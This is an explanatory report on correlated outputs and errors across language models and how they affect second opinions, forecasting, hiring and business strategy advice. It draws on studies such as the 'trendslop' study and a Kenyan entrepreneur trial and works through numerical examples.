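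The two measures also show different trends. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026. Differences between models fell by 10% in overall meaning but rose by 9.6% in sentence-level content. Each model's own answers became more alike on most features. Newer models' answers may therefore be more alike in their general message but differ more in the details. Most of the models studied were small, so the largest commercial models may not follow the same pattern.

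### What models and readers find important

Models also agree with each other about which parts of a text matter. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (July 2026), Nakayashiki and Watanabe had 18 models from 11 developers rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance. They compared each model's top-ranked fifth of sentences with 2,523 sets of passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes.

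In a typical document, each model or reader selected 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers had about 4.1 choices in common, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Some overlap is inevitable if everyone favours sentences of a certain length or near the start. After subtracting the overlap that length and position would predict, 0.6 sentences remained for two readers and 2.8 for the two models.

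Those two models agreed unusually closely. Across all 153 pairs of models, the median agreement beyond chance was 9.3% of the selected sentences, compared with 4.0% for two readers. The smallest models agreed with one another about as much as readers did. No model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with one another.

The comparison favours the models in two ways. Every model received the same instruction, while the readers had none. The researchers also used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. When they selected the models' sentences in the same way as the readers', the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 on one side and two readers on the other fell by half. They could not remove the effect of the instruction, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

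This kind of agreement could affect a decision before anyone asks for a recommendation. If two managers use different chatbots to summarise the same market report, both summaries may leave out the sentence that a human colleague would have marked.

### Asking a second model for a second opinion

Parikh argues that a person who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) call the result "false plurality" in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, meaning that several systems appear to offer independent views but return the same familiar answer.

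When models tend to recommend the same option, their disagreement can be more informative than their agreement. Suppose the founder thinks there is a 60% chance that Poland is the best country. An independent adviser would recommend Poland 80% of the time if it is the best and 20% of the time if it is not. By Bayes' rule, that adviser's agreement raises the founder's estimate from 60% to 86%. Now suppose a second chatbot would recommend Poland 95% of the time if it is the best and 85% of the time if it is not. Its agreement would raise the original 60% to only 63%, but a recommendation of another country would lower it to 33%.

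We can't get the real probabilities for a question about market entry from studies of metaphors and one-word answers. Models may also agree for a harmless reason. Wigler and Tsfasman had nine models produce ranked lists for the 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues used. On 93 of them, the models agreed more than they would by chance. Some requests left little room for different answers. Others had a familiar first answer, but the models also repeatedly gave some of the same less common ideas.

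For a broad question, the founder could therefore ask each chatbot for a ranked list several times and note which options recur below the top choice. Wigler and Tsfasman found that models' lists differed enough for a simple classifier to correctly identify the model behind a set of answers 88% of the time. The models wrote those lists while playing assigned characters, but the result suggests that rival models differ more in their full lists than in their first choices.

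This may not work when the range of answers is narrow. In Parikh's census, when models did not name ketchup as a condiment, they named mustard 91% of the time.

A second model can still help by finding an outdated tariff or a gap in the argument for Poland, although models also tend to make the same errors on questions that have a right answer. The founder would learn more about the distributor in Turkey by asking the sales manager, who has information that both chatbots lack.

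## What happens when many decisions share the same errors

The founder who asks a second chatbot about Poland gains little if both chatbots tend to be wrong about the same countries. The problem grows when hundreds of companies consult the same few models, because many companies may make the same mistake at once. The damage depends on both how often each company is wrong and how closely the companies' errors match.

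### Why averaging works

Suppose three advisers estimate how many Polish households would buy a filter in the first year. The true number is 100,000, and they say 80,000, 110,000 and 125,000. Each misses by at least 10,000, but their average of 105,000 misses by only 5,000, because the low guess offsets the high ones. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, trace this gain to an identity:

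squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

With households counted in thousands, that is 25 = 375 − 350. If all three advisers had said 80,000, the last term would be zero and averaging would not have helped.

Error correlation, written r, measures how far two sources err on the same questions and in the same direction. It is 1 if their errors always rise and fall together and 0 if there is no such pattern. Suppose n sources have errors of the same typical size σ, and every pair has the same r. The variance of their average's error is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. Independent sources would bring it down to σ² divided by their number, so the n sources are worth only

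effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) described this equivalence between dependent sources and a smaller number of independent ones. Adding more sources cannot raise the effective number above 1/r.

| Sources consulted | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
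| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 1.3 |

The formula leaves out any bias that all the sources share on every question. If every adviser overestimates demand by 10%, their average will also be 10% too high.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly helps very little. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small open models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Two answers from the same model had an error correlation of about 0.91, so thirty answers count as 1.1 independent ones. The correlation between answers from different models was 0.59, so thirty of those would count as 1.65.

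The answers to any one question varied independently, but around a wrong value. Averaging thirty answers from one model therefore reduced the typical error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been centred on the correct value, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

### Ten firms and one adviser

Shared errors also matter when nobody averages the decisions. Suppose ten firms each choose between two projects, one of which will fail. Managers working independently choose correctly 70% of the time. An AI that all ten consult chooses correctly 80% of the time and gives them all the same answer.

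| | Independent managers | One shared AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected right choices | 7 | 8 |
| Chance that all ten are right | 2.8% | 80% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 0.0006% | 20% |

Every firm has a reason to use the AI, since doing so cuts its own risk of failure from 30% to 20%. An investor who owns a small share of thousands of unrelated projects might also prefer it. But a bank that has lent to all ten firms could survive three failures but not ten. A country that needs at least one of the firms to develop a working vaccine would also be much safer if the managers made the decisions.

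A few independent decisions remove most of this risk. If eight firms follow the AI and two rely on their own managers, the expected number of right choices falls only from 8 to 7.8, while the chance that all ten fail drops from 20% to 1.8% (0.2 × 0.3²).

But 0.0006% is unrealistically low, because managers read the same trade press and hire the same consultants. If a false belief common in the industry misled all ten managers in 5% of cases, the chance of a total failure would be at least 5% even without AI.

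Giving each firm its own model may not prevent shared errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse the chance that several models all fail on the same case. If the failures come from random variation in training, retraining on the same data can produce a model that gets the case right, but retraining does little good if the data lack the relevant information. Suppose that 1% of a bank's good borrowers have an unusual kind of income. A sample of 100 good borrowers would include none of them 37% of the time, and every model trained on that sample might reject such borrowers. A sample of 500 would miss them only 0.7% of the time.

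### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the largest comparison of models' mistakes, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 350 models. They counted how often two models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had picked the same wrong answer.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random picks |
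|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers allowed for those similarities. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

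These shared mistakes make it less reliable to have one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because their wrong answers counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Most people who get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong say ten cents, even if they work independently and were taught differently. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often people agree when they get these questions wrong.

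*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been roughly 0.02%.

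On this and two similar datasets, nine models counted as 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while Kohli estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8. These figures correspond to error correlations of 0.33 to 0.39 for the models and about 0.08 to 0.16 for people. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the same annotators defined the right answers. If the models agreed on a defensible reading that most annotators missed, Kohli's method would count it as a shared error.

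### Errors in forecasts

Forecasts are closer to business decisions than sentence puzzles are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The outcomes were already known, and a forecast's error was the stated probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

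By the formula, three such models count as 1.2 independent sources. Spiro gives 1.3, but that is the most the formula gives, however many models are added. Spiro puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3 and concludes that the models' correlation is three to five times as high.

That comparison is unsafe, because errors measured against the same yes-or-no outcome are correlated partly by construction. Suppose half of a set of events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing about them pick probabilities at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their forecasts have nothing in common. But both tend to be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so the correlation between their errors is

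r = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.2²) = 0.86

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcome. Now give each forecaster some knowledge, so that they say 63% on average for events that happen and 37% for those that don't, with the same independent variation. Their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and their average squared error is 0.18. The three models' average squared errors were between 0.16 and 0.18.

The 0.77 therefore shows that averaging the models' forecasts gains little, but not that the models reason alike. The human figure came from other research on different questions, so a fair comparison would need individual people's errors on the same 568 events.

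Aitchison and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models' forecasts with each other instead of with the outcome. They used newer models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model specially trained for forecasting differed more. They then tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models, scoring each combination on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it from the best combination lowered the score by 1.7 points, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. These differences are rough because the researchers chose the best combination using the same questions on which they scored it.

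### Whether the models' errors have spread to people

Models with correlated errors can distort many human judgments only if people adopt those errors. Spiro tested whether this had happened on 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after the start of February 2023, to see whether the crowd had moved towards the models' answer.

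The crowd had moved towards the models' answer, but the true outcome explained the movement. After adjusting for the outcome, the crowd moved an estimated 2.3% of the distance towards the models (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%). If the models' answer was 20 points away, the best estimate is a shift of about half a point.

The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the lack of a clear result is weak evidence that no spread occurred. Spiro also generated the models' forecasts in 2025, while people forecasting in early 2023 could only have consulted much earlier models. Metaculus forecasters also have less reason than most people to defer to AI, because the crowd's average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model.

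The models may instead have learned errors that people already made. Before ChatGPT, the crowd overestimated probabilities on much the same topics as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. But this correlation covers only five topics, and chance could produce one that high.

### How much agreement to expect

Two models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right, or 70% overall. If the models err independently on any given question, both will be wrong on about 15% of questions. Someone who knew only their overall accuracy would expect 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and might conclude that the models were copying each other.

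Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, and allowed for difficulty. In their model,

probability of a right answer = Φ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how strongly ability matters for it, and Φ turns the result into a probability. On the Helm data, most of the unexplained agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

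However, Jo and colleagues had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model fails on a question because all learned from the same flawed text, this method classes the question as hard and does not count the shared failure as excess agreement. OpenAI's models seemed hardly correlated when analysed alone, but correlation appeared once the analysis included other companies' models, which tended to fail on different questions. The researchers also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement. They conclude that the Helm data cannot establish whether there is excess agreement, but that the more varied HuggingFace models do show some, linked to shared developers and model families.

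Kohli may have reached a different conclusion because of how the study measured difficulty. Kohli sorted questions by how much people disagreed about them, and found that this accounted for only 7% to 14% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy on the main dataset. Questions that are hard for models are apparently not always the ones people disagree about.

A bank that has lent to ten firms loses the same amount whatever caused their shared failure, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Replacing the AI with ten managers will not help much if the question is hard for everyone, but if it is hard only for the models, the managers will catch what the models miss.

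### When a better algorithm leads to worse hiring

In the ten-firm example, sharing an AI increased the risk of a joint failure but still improved the average choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that when firms compete, sharing a more accurate algorithm can make even the average choice worse.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The two evaluators are equally accurate and err independently, and the algorithm is more accurate than either. The firms hire in random order. The first takes its top-ranked candidate, and the second takes its highest-ranked candidate among those left. The model assumes that candidates always accept, that each is worth the same to both firms, and that the firms know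 how accurate the rankings are.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth €90,000, €60,000 and €30,000 to an employer. A human evaluator ranks the best one first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. Under the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order, a firm's average hire is worth these amounts, in thousands of euros:

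| This firm uses | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its evaluator | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| The algorithm | 68.2 | 67.0 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with 67.0 instead of the 67.2 they would have had with their evaluators. The loss comes from the firm that hires second, which has to settle for the second choice in the shared ranking. An independent evaluator might have noticed that the algorithm had underrated someone.

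Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a case exists for any level of human accuracy, provided two conditions hold. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm hiring second must also do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but some other models of ranking errors do not. Under the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another case, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one.

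The loss is also small, at about 0.4% of the value hired in the example above and 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's. Much of that difference comes from the scale, since their candidates are worth zero on average. In their example with three firms, average value falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss also occurs only when the algorithm is just slightly better than the evaluators. In the three-candidate example, both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If it is more accurate than that, both firms gain.

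### The case that sharing does little harm

Raghavan has since partly defended shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) find most of the common objections weaker than critics suppose.

The best-known objection is that one algorithm used everywhere could shut the same person out of every job. A simulation by Kim and colleagues seems to support it. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

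Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people who get interviews is different from the number who get jobs. If 90 firms each hire one person from 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms share one algorithm or use ninety, although sharing changes which ten. The same is roughly true of loans if lenders have a fixed amount to lend. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring itself, applicants who found a job got one they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the most sought-after applicants had several offers to choose from.

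Employers in that simulation did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Recent models had more correlated errors than a random selection, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that firms are free to stop using a shared algorithm. If every competitor overlooks the same good candidates, a firm can profit by finding them. They cite a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that firms achieve at least half the best possible total value when each chooses its own ranking method. Hedden and Raghavan expect the loss to be much smaller than half in ordinary cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that sharing does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in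 *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, find that the outcome can improve greatly when firms consider their competitors instead of just following the algorithm's recommendation.

A shared algorithm can outperform many separate ones if it combines their information. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms made the best hires when they all used the average of every firm's independent estimates. Hires were slightly worse when each firm used its own estimate, and worst when all firms shared a single ordinary estimate. But to build the average, every firm must first collect its own information and then give it to its competitors.

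### Options that nobody tries

Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling the objection that a shared system may stop people from trying uncertain options. Suppose the first German company to sell filters in Turkey fails because of a bad distributor. An AI that learns from this result may stop recommending Turkey to anyone, so no new evidence would correct it. If five groups of companies learned only from their own experience, and each had an independent 20% chance of giving up on Turkey too soon, the chance that all five would do so is about 0.03%.

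Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for repeated choices between two options, when everyone picks whichever looks better at the time. Over a long enough period, people who share all their information are more likely to miss the better option than people in separate groups. Hiring limits the problem, because firms cannot all employ the same person and most have to try someone further down the list. But in a simulation of repeated hiring, firms with independent starting information still did better than firms that shared the same limited information. Firms that pooled all their information at the start did better still.

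Choosing a market is less protected against shared errors than hiring is. Ten filter companies can all enter Poland, and nothing forces any of them to try Turkey. Competition may push some to look elsewhere as Poland becomes crowded, but only if their managers think of an alternative that the AI left out. A few such companies may be enough to supply the missing evidence, if others find out how they fared.

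## When a model's default strategy replaces the organisation's aims

If a chatbot advises ten filter companies to enter the Polish market, it may be right about the tariff and the number of households and still give some of them bad advice. One company can afford two years of losses, while another would go bankrupt after one. Strategic misalignment here means that a recommendation fits general opinion, or the model's own tendencies, better than it fits the organisation's goals, resources and rivals. Fact-checking may not reveal it, because every statement in the recommendation can be true.

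### How a fixed recommendation can look tailored

Suppose the founder of the water-filter company asks a chatbot whether to sell a premium brand or the cheapest filter on the market. The founder explains that the company has 40 employees, an unusually efficient factory and owners who mostly want to avoid a loss. The chatbot recommends the premium brand because a firm with 40 employees cannot match the prices of large rivals. If the founder had described a firm with 4,000 employees, the chatbot might have recommended a premium brand too, because a large firm can afford the advertising.

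Both replies mention the company's size and give a plausible reason, so the size seems to have determined the answer. The founder sees only one reply and cannot tell that the other company would have received the same recommendation. The reply also leaves out the efficient factory, the best argument for low prices, and the owners' fear of a loss, an argument against spending heavily on a brand. To find out whether these facts mattered, the founder would have to change them and ask again.

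### Seven models and seven strategic choices

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested whether models adapt their advice in this way. For the study, which appeared in Harvard Business Review, they asked seven leading models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two options in seven strategic dilemmas. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study, lists them:

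- Differentiation or commoditisation: selling something distinctive, or a standard product at a low price.
- Augmentation or automation: using technology to help employees, or to do their work.
- Long-term or short-term results.
- Exploration or exploitation: looking for new products and markets, or getting more from existing ones.
- Collaboration or competition.
- Radical or incremental change.
- Centralisation or decentralisation.

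The models mostly chose differentiation, augmentation and the long term. They differed notably only on the choice between exploration and exploitation, where ChatGPT tended towards exploration and some others leaned towards exploitation. Romasanta and colleagues call the models' tendency to choose fashionable ideas "trendslop".

The researchers ran 15,000 simulations, according to *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026). They reworded the prompts and asked for pros and cons, but in many cases the models kept a strong preference for the same strategy. They also varied the company, from a start-up to a conglomerate. The University of Duisburg-Essen's summary describes the effect of detailed company descriptions as modest, and a newsletter, Weekly AI Marketing Brief, puts it at about 11%. This could mean 11 percentage points or 11%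 of the original preference, but the difference is small when a preference is strong. A model that chose differentiation 95% of the time would still choose it 84% or 85% of the time.

When the researchers did not force a choice, the models often recommended both options, such as a distinctive product at the lowest price. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary, such hybrid strategies can leave a company without clear priorities. Suppose a successful premium brand requires €600,000 of advertising, the lowest price requires €600,000 of new machinery, and the filter company has €800,000. Splitting the money evenly would pay for neither. Advice to combine strategies is not always wrong, since a company with €1.2 million could do both, but here the chatbot has left the founder to make the difficult choice between them.

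### Why models may prefer the fashionable option

Romasanta and colleagues blame the training text, in which "differentiation" and "augmentation" have positive associations and "commoditisation" sounds outdated. *Mean Articulation Machines* likewise attributes both language models' good and bad performance to their sensitivity to how often patterns occur in training data. But frequency alone probably does not explain the preferences, because the models' favourite answers in Parikh's census were seldom the most common words.

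Models also tend to choose pleasant words when nothing depends on the choice. Alonso (2026) asked 42 models to choose between pairs of words and collected 48,316 answers. With both orders of each pair combined, the models chose "sweet" over "bitter" 90.6% of the time and "smooth" over "rough" 88.3% of the time. Models may therefore choose differentiation partly because the word is pleasant. To test this, researchers could describe the low-cost strategy as "making clean water affordable" and see whether more models choose it.

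The order of the options also affects a model's choice. Columbia Business School describes an experiment in which models judged which of two sets of countries was more similar to a third. They chose the set listed first 63% of the time over 5,447 prompts, and 64% of the time in a simpler version with 64,800 trials. Labels had a larger effect. Models chose the set labelled B over the one labelled C 74% of the time.

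Whether a model favours earlier or later options can depend on how good the options are. In *Fragile Preferences* (2025), which tested choices between résumés and between colours, models favoured the first option when all the options were good and later ones when quality was lower. If a manager lists several reasonable strategies with the current favourite first, the model may therefore recommend that favourite because of its position.

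Researchers can separate the effect of option order from a model's preference by asking each question twice, with the options swapped the second time. Suppose one model recommends differentiation 95% of the time when it is listed first and 80% when it is listed second. The order effect is 15 points, but the model still has a strong preference for differentiation, which it recommends 87.5% of the time on average. A second model that recommends it 64% of the time when it is listed first and 36% when it is listed second averages 50%, so it has no preference. A founder who asks either model only once cannot tell how much the order affected the answer.

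### Leanings about growth, culture and AI

Organisations also differ in what they value. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) tested three models on everyday dilemmas and found that all three consistently preferred exploration and growth to benevolence and connection. If models lean the same way in business, they could recommend expansion to a family firm that mainly wants to keep jobs in its town. The dilemmas concerned people's personal lives, so the study does not show that models do this in business.

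*CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models a choice of defensible responses, each reflecting the values of one of ten cultural groups. On average, the models chose the Nordic response 20.2% of the time, the Germanic response 12.4% and the sub-Saharan African response 11.5%. An even split would give each group 10%. The models shared this preference for the Nordic response, but it was far weaker than their preferences about strategy, since they chose another group's response about four-fifths of the time.

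A model may also be biased towards AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models rank AI above other plausible options when people ask what to study or where to invest. One of its tests changes only a job's title and compares the salaries that models estimate. A company choosing between AI software and a new production line would want to know whether the model advising it has this bias.

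Misalignment should be easier to detect in military planning, because commanders usually state an objective. However, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) assesses models' military decisions against legal and moral limits, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, but not against a mission. It cites earlier research in which off-the-shelf models differed in how readily they escalated simulated conflicts. Two commanders with the same orders could therefore receive different advice if their staffs used different models.

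### What a shared preference does and does not prove

The seven strategic dilemmas have no known right answers, so Romasanta and colleagues could measure which strategies the models tended to recommend but not how often those recommendations were wrong. Differentiation may suit most companies. If it suits 80 companies out of 100 and low prices suit the other 20, an adviser who recommends differentiation to everyone will be right 80% of the time, more often than one who studies each company and is right 75% of the time.

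| Right recommendations | 80 companies suited to differentiation | 20 companies suited to low prices | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same advice for everyone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Advice based on each company | 60 | 15 | 75 |

The adviser who ignores the companies' circumstances is right more often overall, but gives the wrong advice to every company suited to low prices. None of the 100 companies learns anything about its own situation from the advice, so a founder who already knew that differentiation suits 80% of companies would learn nothing new.

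The small effect of context is stronger evidence of misalignment, but only if the contexts should have changed the answer. If half the descriptions were of companies suited to low prices, an ideal adviser would have switched in half the cases, and a shift of 11% would be far too small. If only a tenth were of such companies, the shift would be about right. Knowing that a company is a start-up or a conglomerate is not enough to decide whether it should compete on price. A better test would use companies for which experienced strategists agree that the unfashionable option is right, and count how often the models choose it.

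The study also didn't observe any managers acting on the advice. Managers might reject a recommendation that doesn't account for their factory, or phrase the question so that the chatbot recommends what they already wanted. The INSEAD trial, reported in *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, did observe people using a model, but not whether they adopted its default strategy.

Romasanta and colleagues provide good evidence that the models they tested shared strong defaults, but weak evidence that these defaults harm companies. To measure harm, researchers need to know how businesses perform after receiving AI advice.

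### AI advice for small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran such an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, whose businesses included fast-food outlets, poultry farms and computer shops. The researchers randomly gave some of them a business mentor based on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp as often as they liked. It answered each question with three to five pieces of practical advice. The others received a standard business guide.

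The mentor's instructions included background on small Kenyan businesses so that it would suggest, for example, borrowing from family or an informal cooperative when a generic chatbot might suggest venture capital. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed the entrepreneurs four times about revenue and profit, and 97% completed every survey. The table shows the effect of having the mentor, in standard deviations of business performance.

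| Entrepreneurs | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Below-median performance before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Above-median performance before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

The weaker businesses lost the equivalent of nearly 10% of revenue or profit, and the stronger ones gained about 15%. The gain alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be (0.27 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.48).

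The researchers have changed their explanation for this difference. In 2024, Otis and colleagues thought the weaker entrepreneurs did worse because they asked for help with harder tasks. The version in Management Science, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, concludes that neither the questions nor the AI's advice seems to explain the result, and suggests that the difference lies in which advice the entrepreneurs put into practice. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* explains that everyone received both generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or investing in advertising, and more tailored ones. According to Columbia Business School, the weaker entrepreneurs were more likely to act on the generic ones.

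The same advice to lower prices can suit one business and hurt another. Suppose two stalls each sell a meal for 100 shillings, but the meal costs one stall 50 shillings to make and the other 80. If both cut the price to 90, the first stall's profit per meal falls from 50 to 40, so it needs 25% more customers to earn as much as before. The second stall's profit per meal falls from 20 to 10, so it needs twice as many.

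The split could also have arisen because weaker businesses had thinner margins, so that generic advice harmed them more even if both groups followed it equally often. The researchers randomised who received the mentor, but not who ran a strong business or which suggestions people followed. The trial is therefore better evidence that the effects differed than of why they differed.

Lowering prices was also one of the common generic suggestions in the Kenyan results, which suggests that models don't always recommend differentiation. The question, the type of business and the model all differed from those in the Harvard Business Review study. A model's default strategy may depend on the kind of business the prompt appears to come from.

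### Judging business plans and new ventures

Evidence that favours AI comes from studies in which models write or evaluate business plans. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) compared plans written by a language model with plans from entrepreneurs applying to a leading accelerator, a programme that supports new companies. The researchers had a model correct the entrepreneurs' grammar and spelling so careless writing would not count against them. Evaluators gave the AI's plans similar or slightly higher scores on average, and were about as interested in investing in them.

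However, nobody started the companies in the AI's plans, and the evaluators may have shared the model's bias towards fashionable strategies. The same problem arises when models do the evaluating. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared AI rankings of 60 business models (plans for how a company makes money) with experts' rankings. The AI's evaluations were often inconsistent and biased. Combining many of them produced rankings that tended to resemble the experts', but this is only useful if the experts are right.

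In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) avoided this problem by comparing forecasts with results. They chose 30 US technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. For every pair of projects, each model predicted which would raise more. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, giving each model 870 comparisons, so a habit of choosing the first option could not consistently favour one project. They gave the same information to 346 managers and three investors with MBAs.

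The correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.45 for the human evaluators. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It ordered 79% of pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster. Combining human and AI forecasts did no better than using the best model alone.

The correlation of 0.74 is based on only 30 projects, so it is considerably uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.87, and choosing the best of many models after seeing the results somewhat inflates the figure. But several models did better than every human evaluator, so the general result does not depend on one model doing well by chance.

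These results suggest that models do more than repeat buzzwords, because a model that ignored the details of each project could not have ranked them so well. But Kickstarter projects succeed by appealing to thousands of backers, so a good sense of general opinion helps to predict which ones will succeed. The researchers measured how much money each project raised, not whether it was profitable or suited its founders' aims. A model can be good at predicting which products people will like and still recommend one that a company cannot afford to make.

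### When rivals receive the same advice

Good forecasts are also less valuable to a company if its rivals have them. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that foresight may become a commodity that everyone can buy and that gives nobody an advantage. The loss can be greater when the advice is about where to compete, because the best choice then depends on what rivals choose.

Suppose the market for premium filters yields a total profit of €1.2 million a year, and the market for cheap filters yields €900,000. Five companies each choose one market, and companies that choose the same market share its profit equally. The premium market is more profitable, so a chatbot that considers each company by itself recommends it to all five.

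| Premium companies | Cheap companies | Profit per premium company | Profit per cheap company | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | €240,000 | – | €1,200,000 |
| 4 | 1 | €300,000 | €900,000 | €2,100,000 |
| 3 | 2 | €400,000 | €450,000 | €2,100,000 |

If all five companies follow the advice, each earns €240,000 and nobody serves the customers who want cheap filters. A single company that ignored the advice would earn €900,000. If three companies sell premium filters and two sell cheap ones, each earns at least €400,000, and any company that switched would earn only €300,000. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring example, each firm gained by using the shared algorithm whatever its competitor did, but here the advice is wrong for a company whose four rivals have already followed it.

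The example probably understates the loss from crowding, because five premium brands might also cut their prices to compete. But companies can leave a market when they see that it is crowded. Leaving is easy for a company that has only designed a new label, but expensive for one that has built a factory for premium filters.

Not all shared advice has this problem. Collecting unpaid bills sooner helps a filter company just as much when its rivals do the same. Differentiation is especially vulnerable because its value comes from being unlike one's rivals. If chatbots suggest the same recyclable cartridge to all five companies, customers will see five similar products, although each company paid to be distinctive.

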